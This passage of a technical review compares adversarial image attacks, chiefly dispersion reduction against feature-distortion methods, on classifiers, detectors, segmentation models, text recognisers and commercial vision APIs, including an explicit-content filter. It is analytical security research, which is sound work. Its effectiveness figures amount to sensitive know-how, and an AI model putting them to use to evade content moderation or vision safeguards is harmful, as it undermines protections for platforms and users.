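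Small samples have remained common. *Enhancing Targeted Attack Transferability via Diversified Weight Pruning* (2022) reports 50% on 100 images against 43% for the next-best method, a 7-point lead with a margin of error of about 14 points. *Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) used 60 images on Baidu's service and reports a lead of at least 5%, which could be as few as three images. It also checks whether the correct label disappears from the top five, a test that would help to separate labels that DR removed from labels that it only pushed down the list.

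Most of these tests target image labels. *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* (2022) shows altered images that fooled Google's object-detection service, but this later work has no close counterpart to DR's results on explicit content and text.

### Later attacks on text recognisers

Recent studies confirm that text recognisers are vulnerable to small perturbations, but they provide little evidence about transfer from an image classifier. *TopoReformer* (2025) reports attack success rates near 100% on five undefended, openly available recognisers. CRNN, one of the five, still read roughly half of the characters correctly, another case in which character accuracy was higher than the success rate suggests.

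*AIRRI* (2026) measured both character and word errors on document images, using attacks that repeatedly query the recogniser, which the DR threat model rules out. With a budget of 64, four times DR's, the strongest attack gave the recogniser GOT-OCR a character error rate of 58% and a word error rate of 80% on isolated lines of text from one dataset. When GOT-OCR read the whole page, its character error rate stayed near zero, apparently because it used the surrounding text to correct local damage. GOT-OCR is a vision-language model, which processes images and language together, and such models may be harder to disrupt than the services DR attacked in 2019. This advantage might be smaller on images like those in COCO-Text, because a street sign offers much less context than a page.

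Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep OCR Systems*, attacked DeepSeek-OCR, which converts a page into a single string of text. They call transfer attacks "unreliable" for such a specialised target, but they do not test one. Their own attack queries the model and uses only the text it returns. Some outputs were badly corrupted, repeating text endlessly or omitting passages, but none of the nine pages completed in their formal pilot met their criterion for success.

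That criterion is very strict. Sun and colleagues measure the similarity between the original transcript $a$ and the new one $b$ as

$$\rho(a,b) = \frac{2M}{|a|+|b|}$$

$M$ is the total length of the matching passages, and $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths of the two transcripts. A page counts as a success only if $\rho$ is 0.05 or less. By this measure, "STOP HAWMER TIME" and "STO) HAWWER TWC" have a similarity of 0.71, even though DR scored a complete success on the words in that image. The two sets of results use standards that are too different to compare, so the nine failures do not mean that DeepSeek-OCR resists attacks that would defeat Google's 2019 service.

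### Changes to Google's services since 2019

Google has replaced several of the models that Jia and colleagues attacked. It introduced a new text-detection model in October 2021, with a 90-day trial before it replaced the old one, according to Google Cloud's *Service announcements* (2021). A release note from December 2023, reposted by API Evangelist (2023), lists new models for text detection and object localisation. Google Cloud announced an improved label-detection model in August 2024.

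None of these notices mentions the explicit-content model, so it is unclear whether DR's strongest Google result applies to the current version of SafeSearch. The 2019 scores for labels, objects and text come from models that Google has since replaced. The newer models could be either more or less robust, since Mao and colleagues found that a commercial service's accuracy on clean images did not predict how well it resisted transfer attacks.

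## Flattening compared with other feature-disrupting objectives

Apart from dispersion amplification, all the attacks compared with DR so far raise a classifier's loss. Several others resemble DR more closely because they also disturb a middle layer and ignore labels, but they have a different objective. DR reduces the spread of the current image's activations without comparing them with those of the clean image. Most of the others push the feature map away from the clean one, whether or not it becomes flatter.

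### Distance, relative strength and direction

The simplest rival maximizes the distance between the two feature maps:

$$\max_{x'} \; \frac{\|f_k(x')-f_k(x)\|_2}{\|f_k(x)\|_2} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The denominator depends only on the clean image, so it affects the gradient's size but not its direction. Naseer and colleagues used this idea in two attacks, neural representation distortion and self-supervised perturbation (SSP). Of the two, only SSP appears alongside DR in a later comparison.

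In *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020) tested the distance formula above both alone and as a term in a more elaborate attack. The elaborate attack trains a small network to estimate, from a middle layer, the probability that an image belongs to its true class, and then lowers that probability. They computed perturbations on DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 and tested them on VGG-19, using ten ImageNet classes. Without the distance term, the elaborate attack often did worse than a momentum attack on the classifier's output, but adding the term generally made it the strongest attack. At a budget of 8 and with the best layer, this combined attack fooled VGG-19 on an average of 79% of images, 27 percentage points more than the best attack on the output. The distance term alone usually came second, and was narrowly the best with DenseNet-121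 as the surrogate. Class information added fairly little once the attack was moving the features far from their original values.

Ganeshan, Vivek and Babu (2019), in *FDA*, proposed the Feature Disruptive Attack, which divides the activations into two groups. An activation is "strong" if, in the clean image, it exceeds the average of all the channels at the same position, and "weak" if it falls below that average. The attack then raises the weak group relative to the strong one, at every non-linear layer of the network:

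$$\max_{x'} \; \sum_k \log \frac{\|f_k(x')_{\text{weak}}\|_2}{\|f_k(x')_{\text{strong}}\|_2}$$

Ganeshan and colleagues reason that strong activations support the current prediction and weak ones do not. They admit that this is only approximately true but found it good enough in practice.

Like the Feature Disruptive Attack, DR lowers strong activations and raises weak ones, but DR pulls both towards the mean. If an activation starts at 4 in a map with a mean of 2, DR lowers it towards 2 and would raise it if it fell below 2. The Feature Disruptive Attack keeps lowering it towards 0, because its value in the clean image put it in the strong group.

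A third objective minimizes the cosine similarity between the two maps:

$$\min_{x'} \; \frac{f_k(x')\cdot f_k(x)}{\|f_k(x')\|_2\,\|f_k(x)\|_2}$$

The cosine is 1 if the two maps have the same pattern of activations, even if their overall strength differs, and 0 if they are at right angles. Activations are never negative after a ReLU, so the cosine cannot fall below 0. It reaches 0 when the only positive activations are ones that were zero for the clean image.

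Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, use this objective to attack video classifiers. They justify it by assuming that the correct class's weights resemble the clean activations, much as DR's covariance argument does. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, use the cosine objective to train a generator, a network that takes in any image and outputs an altered one. Like the DR paper, they describe the aim as making the features "featureless". That description fits DR better than the cosine objective, since a map at right angles to the clean one can be full of strong activations that belong to something else.

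Attacks that compare the clean and perturbed images' feature maps have to start from a slightly altered image. At the clean image, the distance between the maps is at its minimum and their cosine similarity is at its maximum, so neither gives a useful gradient. Wei and colleagues start by adding 0.01 to every pixel value on the 0-to-255 scale. DR can start from the clean image because a natural image's feature map is not flat.

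### The objectives on a small example

The activations from the earlier examples, $a = (4, 0, 1, 3)$, show how much the objectives can differ. For the Feature Disruptive Attack, suppose the four values are channels at one position. Their mean is 2, so the first and last are strong and the middle two are weak. The last column uses the earlier "dog", "cat" and "car" weights.

| Activations | Standard deviation | Distance from clean | Cosine with clean | Weak-to-strong ratio | Predicted class |
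|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean: (4, 0, 1, 3) | 1.83 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 | Dog |
| Halved: (2, 0, 0.5, 1.5) | 0.91 | 2.55 | 1 | 0.2 | Dog |
| Doubled: (8, 0, 2, 6) | 3.65 | 5.10 | 1 | 0.2 | Dog |
| Flat: (2, 2, 2, 2) | 0 | 3.16 | 0.78 | 1 | Cat |
| Replaced: (0, 5, 0, 0) | 2.50 | 7.14 | 0 | Unlimited | Cat |

The flat map is the best possible result for DR, but its cosine similarity with the clean map is still 0.78. The map (0, 5, 0, 0) is the best possible result for the cosine objective if activations cannot be negative, but it is worse than no attack under DR's objective because its spread is larger than the clean map's. Both maps change the prediction to "cat". The flat map gives logits of 6 for "cat" and 2 for "dog", a margin of 4, while (0, 5, 0, 0) gives logits of 5 and −5, a margin of 10.

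Some changes improve an attack's objective without harming the model's prediction. Halving every activation gets DR halfway to its goal, but the pattern is the same and "dog" still scores highest. Doubling every activation produces a greater distance from the original features than complete flattening does, but it increases the lead of "dog". Neither change affects the cosine or the weak-to-strong ratio, because these don't depend on the overall scale. In a real network, biases and confidence cutoffs can make shrinking the activations harmful, but it may not affect a classifier that picks the highest logit.

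How much flattening changes the direction of a map depends on how uneven the map was. The cosine between a map and its completely flattened version is

$$\frac{\bar a}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i^2}}$$

The cosine similarity between the map (4, 0, 1, 3) and its completely flattened version is the map's mean divided by its root mean square, which is 2 divided by 2.55, or 0.78. For a map with 90 zeros and ten activations of 10, it is 1 divided by 3.16, or 0.32. Complete flattening would therefore change the direction of such a sparse map a great deal.

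However, DR is unlikely to get that far on a sparse map if it measures dispersion after the ReLU, because the ReLU blocks the gradient at the zeros. Lowering the ten strong values from 10 to 5 while the zeros stay at zero halves the standard deviation but leaves the cosine similarity to the original map at exactly 1. DR's loss would fall steadily while the later layers received the same pattern at half the strength. A cosine attack can't lower the similarity by scaling all the activations equally, so it has to suppress some more than others or switch on new ones.

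### Earlier attacks across tasks

A November 2018 preprint by Naseer and colleagues presented neural representation distortion as an attack that works across tasks, and tested images computed on classifiers against detection and segmentation models. It appeared six months before the first version of the DR paper and a year before the version in which Lu and colleagues claim to be the first to study cross-task attacks, so their claim is wrong if taken literally.

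Ganeshan and colleagues' paper, which came out in September 2019 between the two DR preprints, also includes a test on a different task, photo captioning. The target was Show-and-Tell, a captioning model built from an Inception-v3 classifier and then trained as a whole for another 2 million steps. Ganeshan and colleagues computed perturbations on the original Inception-v3 in ten steps, with a budget of 8. They scored the captions with CIDEr, which measures how well captions match human-written ones.

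| Input to the captioning model | CIDEr |
|---|---|
| Clean images | 103.2 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.2 |
| PGD | 48.0 |
| Feature Disruptive Attack | 4.9 |
| Pure noise instead of a photograph | 2.8 |

Under the Feature Disruptive Attack, the captions were almost as bad as those for pure noise, while PGD with the same budget left nearly half of the score intact. A missing label can't explain the difference, because this version of PGD used the surrogate's own prediction, which is always available. DR's results on ImageNet agree with this, since its lead over the baselines there was about as large as on datasets without suitable labels. In both cases the benefit seems to come from attacking the features directly.

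Another of their measurements suggests why an attack on the output leaves so much of the original information in the features. On ResNet-152, with a budget of 4, PGD changed 99.5% of the classifier's predictions, but the new label had ranked about 21st out of 1,000 on average before the attack, so it was often one the classifier already found fairly plausible. The Feature Disruptive Attack changed slightly fewer predictions, 97.7%, but its new labels had ranked about 413th on average. A captioning model can still write a roughly correct sentence about a terrier if the features resemble a hound's, but not if they suggest an unrelated object.

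The captioning test is easier than DR's tests because the target model was built from the surrogate. It therefore gives little evidence of whether the same perturbation would disrupt a captioning model with a different backbone. DR's remaining contributions are its dispersion objective and the range of its tests, which covered seven public models and four commercial services.

### Classifiers trained on other images

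DR did well compared with attacks on the output when the targets were detectors and segmentation models. It did much worse in the study by Zhang and colleagues, who computed perturbations on ImageNet classifiers and tested them on classifiers for seven other datasets. The four coarse-grained datasets were CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and STL-10, which contain everyday objects and animals, and SVHN, which contains house numbers. The three fine-grained datasets require a model to distinguish 200 kinds of bird, 196 kinds of car or 100 kinds of aircraft.

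This is transfer between datasets rather than between tasks, since every target still assigns one label to an image. But the problem that motivated DR remains. ImageNet has no class for a house number and no separate classes for most of the aircraft, so PGD and DIM presumably had to raise the loss on a label that was irrelevant to the target's task. DR should therefore have done well here if its main advantage were avoiding labels.

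The perturbation budget was 10. The iterative attacks all used 100 steps of size 4, the settings Lu and colleagues chose for DR. The table gives the average accuracy after the attack, so lower scores mean more damage. Without an attack, the averages were 85.4% on the coarse-grained datasets and 90.9% on the fine-grained ones, with three target models per dataset.

| Targets | Surrogate | PGD | DIM | DR | SSP | Cosine generator |
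|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse-grained | VGG-16 | 74.2 | 71.6 | 69.3 | 67.2 | 59.9 |
| Coarse-grained | VGG-19 | 74.1 | 71.5 | 68.5 | 68.2 | 59.9 |
| Coarse-grained | ResNet-152 | 77.8 | 72.7 | 73.1 | 70.8 | 64.6 |
| Coarse-grained | DenseNet-169 | 76.8 | 73.0 | 72.7 | 70.9 | 66.7 |
| Fine-grained | VGG-16 | 84.3 | 71.5 | 86.3 | 66.5 | 51.1 |
| Fine-grained | VGG-19 | 84.4 | 72.0 | 85.7 | 67.7 | 58.7 |
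| Fine-grained | ResNet-152 | 79.8 | 65.0 | 83.3 | 66.5 | 47.1 |
| Fine-grained | DenseNet-169 | 84.1 | 68.1 | 80.8 | 48.7 | 29.2 |

On the coarse-grained datasets, DR beat PGD with every surrogate and DIM with three of the four, though its lead with DenseNet-169 was only 0.3 points. Its advantage over DIM came mostly from the two CIFAR datasets. On SVHN, DIM beat DR with all four surrogates.

DR had little effect on the fine-grained datasets. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, it lowered the targets' accuracy by less than 5 points, while DIM lowered it by 19. Even PGD, the weakest baseline in the original DR experiments, lowered accuracy more than DR did with three of the four surrogates. VGG-16 was DR's least effective surrogate here, although it had been the most effective against detectors. Sampling error cannot explain gaps this large, because even the smallest test set has 3,333 images and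 a margin of error of about 1 point.

These results also make it less likely that DR typically removes an object's details but leaves its overall form, which Google's "barn owl" example had suggested. If it did, models that rely on small details to tell species apart should have lost the most accuracy, but they kept nearly all of it. The smaller budget may partly explain this.

DR was weakest on ImageNet itself. The next table shows the average results over the six ImageNet classifiers other than the surrogate, and lists the surrogate's accuracy separately.

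| Attack | VGG-16 surrogate: other models | VGG-16 surrogate: itself | DenseNet-169 surrogate: other models | DenseNet-169 surrogate: itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.8 | 70.1 | 73.9 | 75.8 |
| PGD | 45.2 | 2.5 | 39.6 | 5.0 |
| DIM | 21.1 | 3.3 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| DR | 63.4 | 21.0 | 50.4 | 24.0 |
| SSP | 32.1 | 1.0 | 16.3 | 1.3 |

PGD and DIM have an advantage here because the surrogate and the targets share the same 1,000 classes. SSP, like DR, uses no labels and so lacks this advantage, but it still did far more damage than DR.

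More surprisingly, the surrogate itself, VGG-16, still chose the right one of 1,000 classes for 21% of the images after DR had used the full budget to flatten one of its layers. This contradicts the claim by Lu and colleagues that the following layers cannot obtain any useful information, at least for the partial flattening that a budget of 10 allows. SSP reduced the same network's accuracy to 1%, so changing the features within this budget can destroy almost all of it.

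Zhang and colleagues also varied the layer on which they trained their cosine generator. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, an early layer (conv2.3) worked better against the coarse-grained datasets, a middle one (conv3.8) against the fine-grained ones, and a deep one (conv5.3) against other ImageNet classifiers. Inkawhich and colleagues had found that a surrogate's best layer stays about the same across targets, but all their models were ImageNet classifiers. If the best layer changes with the target's training data, an attacker who knows nothing about the target cannot find it from the surrogate alone. DR's guide for choosing a layer is the size of the drop in standard deviation, which would lead to the same layer for every target.

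One of Zhang and colleagues' refinements gives more weight in the cosine loss to positions in the feature map where the average across channels is high. This lowered the mean fine-grained accuracy over the four surrogates from 46.5% to 36.4% but made almost no difference on the coarse-grained datasets. Like DR's box test on VGG-16, this suggests that changes to the background contribute little.

### Video classifiers

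In the image-to-video study, a 2021 preprint, Wei and colleagues used only ImageNet classifiers to try to fool models that recognise human actions in short clips. Their attack treats each frame as a separate image, lowers the cosine similarity between its altered and clean features, and then reassembles the frames. DR was the only other attack in the study that relied on the same information, and they ran it in the same way.

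The six targets were three kinds of video model, each in two versions, one with a 50-layer backbone and one with a 101-layer backbone. The backbones are ResNets whose filters extend through time as well as across the image. The clips came from UCF-101 and Kinetics-400, which cover 101 and 400 actions. Wei and colleagues attacked one clip per action with a budget of 16, choosing from clips that all the models classified correctly. The table shows the percentage of clips misclassified after the attack, averaged over the six targets, so here higher numbers mean a stronger attack.

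| Surrogate | UCF-101, DR | UCF-101, cosine | Kinetics-400, DR | Kinetics-400, cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 20.8 | 42.7 | 34.7 | 58.2 |
| ResNet-101 | 20.3 | 62.0 | 41.4 | 75.0 |
| SqueezeNet | 14.2 | 38.6 | 28.2 | 54.3 |
| VGG-16 | 17.3 | 35.8 | 27.5 | 55.3 |

The cosine attack did better in all 48 individual comparisons. With 101 clips, a success rate near 20% has a margin of error of about 8 points, but the gaps on UCF-101 range from 18 to 42 points.

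The comparison favours the cosine attack in one respect. Wei and colleagues tested which layers and optimiser settings worked best for their own method, then ran DR with the same settings (Adam with a step of 0.005 for 60 iterations). Those settings still seem to have given DR enough room to change the image. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a step of 0.005 equals about 1.3 units on the 0-to-255 scale, so a pixel can reach its perturbation limit in 13 of the 60 steps. Jia and colleagues had also used Adam for DR in their Google tests, with a step ten times as large. A better choice of layer and step might have closed some of the gap, but closing all of it on UCF-101 with ResNet-101 would have required tripling DR's success rate.

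Combining surrogates also helped the cosine attack, though it had barely helped DR on COCO. Switching from ResNet-101 alone to all four image classifiers raised the cosine attack's average success from 62.0% to 65.7% on UCF-101 and from 75.0% to 77.9% on Kinetics-400. Zhang and colleagues saw a larger effect when they trained their generator on four surrogates instead of VGG-16 alone, which lowered one bird classifier's accuracy from 53.0% to 29.2%.

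The scale of the two losses may explain this difference. A cosine always lies between −1 and 1, so each surrogate contributes to the total on a similar scale, whereas VGG-16 may have dominated the combined DR loss.

Wei and colleagues also measured how the features of a target model changed, which the DR papers never do. As their attack lowered the cosine in an image classifier, they tracked the cosine between the altered and clean features of a video model. Both cosines fell, with correlations close to 1 for all four surrogates. This is direct evidence that a perturbation computed on one network's features also alters another's, but it is weaker than the correlations suggest. Any two curves that fall steadily over 60 steps will be highly correlated, even if one drops by 0.8 and the other by 0.05. It would be more informative to know how far the cosine dropped in the video model, and whether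 it dropped further for the clips that the model got wrong.

### Possible reasons for the reversal

Lu and colleagues found that DR was stronger than PGD in all long runs on COCO and VOC except one or two on YOLOv3. Zhang and colleagues, however, found that PGD beat DR on most of the fine-grained averages and on ImageNet. Several differences between the experiments could explain the conflicting results.

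Generator training is the easiest explanation to rule out. The cosine generator learned from about 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, whereas DR optimizes each image from scratch, and this difference may well explain part of the generator's lead. But PGD, DIM and SSP don't use a generator, and neither does the cosine attack on video, which optimizes each frame directly.

Image size could have contributed to DR's poor fine-grained results. The fine-grained images measured 448 by 448 pixels, while DR's original surrogates mostly took images of 224 by 224. When an object is twice as large, each feature in a middle layer covers a smaller part of it, so flattening that layer might remove texture and leave the larger shape. But image size cannot explain why DR also lost badly on ImageNet, where the images had the original size, or why it lost to DIM on the 32-pixel images of SVHN.

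Zhang and colleagues' implementation of DR may have been weaker than the original, even though it used the published step size and number of steps. With VGG-16 as the surrogate and a budget of 16, Jia and colleagues reported that DR lowered Inception-v3's accuracy to 28.7%. Zhang and colleagues reported 69.2% for the same pair of models with a budget of 10. The smaller budget must account for some of this difference, but 40 points seems too large a gap for the budget alone. The two groups may also have applied DR to different layers. Zhang and colleagues attacked the pooling layer just after conv3.3 in their own method, but they did not specify a layer for DR in their settings.

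The type of target could also matter. Both later studies tested only classifiers, whereas DR's clearest wins were on detectors and segmentation models, where confidence cutoffs may make a weakened signal more damaging. But DR also beat DIM on Google's label and explicit-content services, which are closer to classifiers. DIM ran for only 20 steps in those tests, compared with 100 in Zhang and colleagues' study.

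The remaining difference is the objective itself. In Zhang and colleagues' study, SSP had the same budget, step size and number of steps as DR but did more damage in all eight averages, by 17 to 32 points on the fine-grained datasets. In Wei and colleagues' study, the cosine attack had the same optimiser and budget as DR and did better in every comparison. Two groups with different settings, surrogates and targets thus found that moving features away from their clean values works better than flattening them. Both groups were promoting a rival method and had little reason to look for DR's best layer, so the true gap is probably smaller than the one they report. But only a very large handicap could explain the whole gap, and the small example gives a reason to expect some gap, since shrinking the activations satisfies DR without changing their pattern.

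A researcher could separate the effect of the objective from that of the target type by running SSP and the cosine attack on the seven public models that Lu and colleagues used, with DR's layers and 100 steps of size 4. If DR still did better, its advantage would come from how detectors and segmentation models respond to a weakened signal. If it did worse, its original lead would mostly come from attacking a middle layer.

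## Later tests of what cross-task transfer depends on

No known published study repeats the original DR tables with the same surrogates, targets and images, although Lu and colleagues put their test images online. Two later papers test DR on their own selection of detectors and segmentation models, and one reports that it was weaker than attacks that use class labels. Several other studies omit DR but systematically vary the surrogate and the target, which helps show when a perturbation computed on one model disrupts another.

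### DR as a baseline on detectors and segmentation models

In *Cross-Task Attack*, Zeng, Gong and Jiang (2024) compared DR with their own method, CTA. They attacked two detectors and two segmentation models trained on PASCAL VOC, using the dataset's full 2012 validation set. The table gives the scores at a budget of 16, with lower scores meaning more damage.

| Attack | YOLOv3 (mAP) | Faster R-CNN (mAP) | DeepLabv3 (mIoU) | FCN (mIoU) |
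|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.4 | 51.2 | 76.3 | 70.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 53.7 | 44.7 | 71.2 | 64.2 |
| DR | 38.0 | 30.9 | 59.1 | 50.0 |
| DR with random blur | 36.4 | 29.5 | 58.7 | 48.9 |
| S²I-FGSM | 33.1 | 26.7 | 50.2 | 38.5 |
| S²I-FGSM with three add-ons | 27.1 | 18.9 | 38.1 | 29.5 |
| CTA | 19.5 | 16.5 | 32.1 | 22.7 |

The noise row is a control that the original experiments lacked. Noise lowered the four scores by 5 to 7 points and DR lowered them by 17 to 21, so unoptimised noise can do roughly 30% as much damage as DR. This share is approximate because Zeng and colleagues do not explain how they fitted the noise to the budget. DR did slightly less damage than noise in one test on an FCN trained to resist adversarial examples. At a budget of 10, the model scored 58.7 mIoU under DR and 57.9 under noise, compared with 59.7 on clean images.

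S²I-FGSM raises a classifier's loss while randomly altering the image's frequency content, and the stronger version adds random shifts, scaling and resizing. Both use labels, and both did more damage than DR on all four targets. This reverses the original result, in which DR beat most label-based attacks, but both attacks are newer and stronger than those DR was compared with in 2019. They also use random transformations, which DR does not. Adding random blur, a transformation that *Boosting cross-task adversarial attack with random blur* (2022) proposed for carrying attacks from classifiers to detectors, improved DR by only 0.4 to 1.6 points in these tests.

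The gap may be overstated. At a budget of 10, S²I-FGSM left two ImageNet classifiers with less than 1% accuracy, which attacks rarely achieve on a network other than the surrogate. In the ImageNet comparison by Zhang and colleagues, DIM left other networks with 12% to 21% at the same budget. Zeng and colleagues do not name the surrogates for the attacks they compared with CTA. If the label-based attacks used a surrogate very similar to the targets, their lead over DR would be inflated.

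DR trailed S²I-FGSM by much less when the target wasn't a classifier. At a budget of 16, S²I-FGSM led by 45 and 64 points on the two classifiers, but by only 4 to 12 points on the detectors and segmentation models. This is probably because S²I-FGSM, which is label-based, no longer benefits from sharing its classes with the target.

CTA did the most damage. It trains a generator to move a network's attention away from the regions that matter to three models: a ResNet-50 classifier, an SSD detector and a U-Net segmentation model. Unlike DR's threat model, this approach assumes that the attacker knows which tasks the target performs and has a model for each.

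DR's scores on VOC are hard to reconcile with the original ones. Under attack, Faster R-CNN scored 30.9 mAP here and 2.8 in the original test with VGG-16, and DeepLabv3 scored 59.1 mIoU instead of 21.8. YOLOv3 scored almost the same in both, at 38.0 and 38.2. A generally weak implementation of DR is probably not the explanation, because it would likely have raised YOLOv3's score too. The original targets were trained on COCO, unlike the ones here, and the original images may have been much smaller. Either difference could have made the original targets easier to disrupt.

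Haleta and colleagues ran the second rerun in *Multitask adversarial attack with dispersion amplification*, using COCO images and 200 steps. DR did more damage than FGSM and BIM (another name for I-FGSM), but both are weak baselines for transfer. As written in the paper, the BIM update also moves every pixel by the full budget at each step, which would leave it little room to refine the pattern.

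### Whether the target has to share the surrogate's backbone

Zeng and colleagues attribute DR's weak results to differences in feature extractors across models and tasks, but they do not test this. If they are right, a target should be most vulnerable when its backbone resembles the surrogate's, even if the two models perform different tasks.

*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Monteuuis and Petit, August 2026) tests this idea directly, though with a different attack. The study used six object detectors and five instance segmentation models, which outline each object separately, all fine-tuned on driving scenes from the BDD100k dataset. Chen and colleagues attacked each model in turn on 1,000 images, using 40 steps of PGD with a budget of 16, and then ran all eleven models on the altered images. They created the perturbations by raising the surrogate's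 own task loss, not by using DR.

One set of perturbations, computed on a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone, illustrates the pattern. They lowered RetinaNet, another detector with a ResNet-50, from 28.7 to 2.2 mAP. They also lowered Mask R-CNN, a segmentation model with the same backbone, from 19.8 to 1.5. Both targets lost 92% of their score, even though only one performed the surrogate's task. A second Faster R-CNN, whose backbone was a Swin transformer, fell from 31.8 to 17.0, a loss of just 47%. (Transformers relate distant parts of an image through a mechanism called attention, instead of relying on the small sliding filters of a convolutional network.)

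The next table gives averages, calculated from the full set of results, for perturbations computed on the eight models with a ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbone. Each figure is the share of clean mAP that the target kept. "Same ResNet" means the same depth and design.

| Surrogate's task | Same ResNet, same task | Same ResNet, other task | Transformer, same task | Transformer, other task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
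| Detection | 5% | 7% | 40% | 40% |
| Instance segmentation | 3% | 25% | 44% | 59% |

When the surrogate was a detector, the target's backbone made a large difference to transfer and its task made almost none. When the surrogate was a segmentation model, both mattered, but the backbone mattered more. This supports Chen and colleagues' conclusion that the backbone matters more than the task.

However, the two tasks are unusually similar. Mask R-CNN is essentially Faster R-CNN with an extra branch that outlines the objects, and all the models were trained on the same driving scenes. Moving from an ImageNet classifier to a text recogniser is a much bigger change. Models with the same backbone may also have started from the same pretrained weights, so the results cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of shared weights.

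Transfer between detectors shows a similar pattern. In *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection Using Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion* (2024), Ding, Chen and colleagues tested eight detectors on 2,000 VOC images with a perturbation budget of only 5. One baseline, TOG, raises the surrogate detector's training loss. When the surrogate was a Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 backbone, TOG lowered the average mAP of four detectors with ResNet-50 backbones from 61.5 to 3.8, and that of three detectors with other backbones from 63.1 to 25.4. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) likewise reports that a shared backbone generally increases the damage.

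Attacks can also transfer without a shared backbone. When Ding and colleagues ran TOG on a Mask R-CNN with a Swin transformer backbone, it lowered five detectors with ResNet backbones to an average of 11.2 mAP. TOG did as much damage to ResNet detectors when the surrogate was VFNet, which has a ResNet-50 backbone. All the baselines in this comparison used momentum and random resizing, which may have helped them transfer between architectures better than the plain PGD in the BDD100k study.

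Some targets may be harder to disrupt regardless of the surrogate. Park, Park and Shin (2025), in *FSPGD*, attacked semantic segmentation models with PGD and with their own method, which distorts a middle layer. They used a budget of 8 and always used different encoders for the surrogate and target, although some pairs combined a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101. The table shows some of their mIoU scores on Cityscapes, a dataset of street scenes.

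| Surrogate | Target | Clean | PGD | FSPGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-101) | 67.2 | 19.4 | 3.3 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | SegFormer (transformer) | 60.6 | 48.9 | 41.3 |
| PSPNet (ResNet-50) | Mask2Former (transformer) | 68.2 | 59.7 | 47.3 |
| SegFormer (transformer) | PSPNet (ResNet-50) | 64.6 | 29.9 | 10.1 |
| SegFormer (transformer) | DeepLabv3 (ResNet-101) | 67.2 | 38.3 | 22.1 |
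| SegFormer (transformer) | Mask2Former (transformer) | 68.2 | 48.4 | 39.9 |

Perturbations from SegFormer did far more damage to the two convolutional targets than to Mask2Former, which is a transformer like SegFormer. If transfer depended only on similarity between the source and target models, Mask2Former should have suffered more. The large gap between ResNet and transformer targets in the BDD100k study may therefore be partly due to transformers being harder to disrupt.

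Backbone similarity still had some effect in that study. Perturbations computed on the Swin version of Faster R-CNN reduced mAP by 66% for Mask2Former, which also had a Swin backbone, and by about half for the four segmentation models with ResNets. The gap was smaller in the reverse direction, where the Swin detector lost 30% and the other detectors lost 17% to 20%.

The original DR results suggest that transfer does not require the surrogate and target to share the same backbone architecture. Adversarial examples made on VGG-16 were extremely effective against detectors with ResNet-50 backbones. On COCO, switching the surrogate from VGG-16 to ResNet-152 strengthened DR on only two of the five targets with ResNet backbones, by 0.2 points each. SSD, which uses MobileNet, also failed almost completely under attack. A broader form of the shared-backbone explanation is still plausible, because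 every surrogate and target in those experiments was a convolutional network, and such backbones are often initialized with weights from ImageNet classifiers. Neither later study that ran DR on detectors and segmentation models included a transformer target, so how well DR transfers to transformers is an open question.

### Losses in recent segmentation attacks

DR uses a classifier as the surrogate and a loss that doesn't depend on the task. Recent attacks on segmentation models usually use a different surrogate and often a different loss, but distorting features is still common.

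FSPGD is the closest to DR. Its loss needs no labels, but its surrogate is a segmentation model trained on the same dataset as the target. One part of the loss lowers the cosine similarity between the clean and altered features at each position, much like the cosine objective used on video. The other part deals with repeated objects. If the features of two cars have a cosine similarity above 0.5 in the clean image, the attack tries to make them less similar. It focuses on this second part in the early steps and gradually shifts weight to the first.

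Park and colleagues found that the cosine part was effective alone and the part for repeated objects was weak, but the gradual shift worked better than either. Middle layers gave the best transfer, as they generally did for DR. FSPGD also beat DIM and other label-based attacks on every pair in the table above, which is more evidence that attacking features can work well on segmentation models. DR was not among the baselines, so these results do not show whether flattening would work as well.

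*SegTrans* (Song, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps a loss built for segmentation, the cross-entropy over pixel categories. Song and colleagues argue that segmentation models use context to recover from local damage, for example by using a visible rider to identify an altered motorcycle. SegTrans therefore divides the image into a grid, keeps a random rectangle in each cell and sets everything else to zero. Each step adds up gradients from several masked images, so the perturbation has to work without the full context. Song and colleagues report an average success rate 8.55% above that of the best earlier method, across four segmentation models and three backbones. The attacker needs pixel labels and a surrogate that closely resembles the target, both of which DR was designed to avoid.

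Task-specific losses are more prominent in attacks on SAM3, a 2025 segmentation model that finds every instance of a concept named in a text prompt. SAM3 estimates the probability that the concept is present and multiplies each candidate's score by it. An attacker can therefore make an object disappear by lowering either the probability or the object's score. This resembles the explanation that objects vanish under DR because their confidence falls below a cutoff.

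Wang, Zhang and Yang (2026), in *Universal Concept Disruption for SAM3 Image Segmentation*, combined both approaches. They trained a single perturbation, with a budget of 8, for all images and prompts. Their loss lowers the final scores, shrinks and displaces the masks, and pushes the shared image features away from their clean values. Average mask precision over five datasets fell from 59.4 to 18.7. Removing the feature term weakened the attack more than removing any other part, which suggests that disturbing shared features helps even when the attacker can target the task directly.

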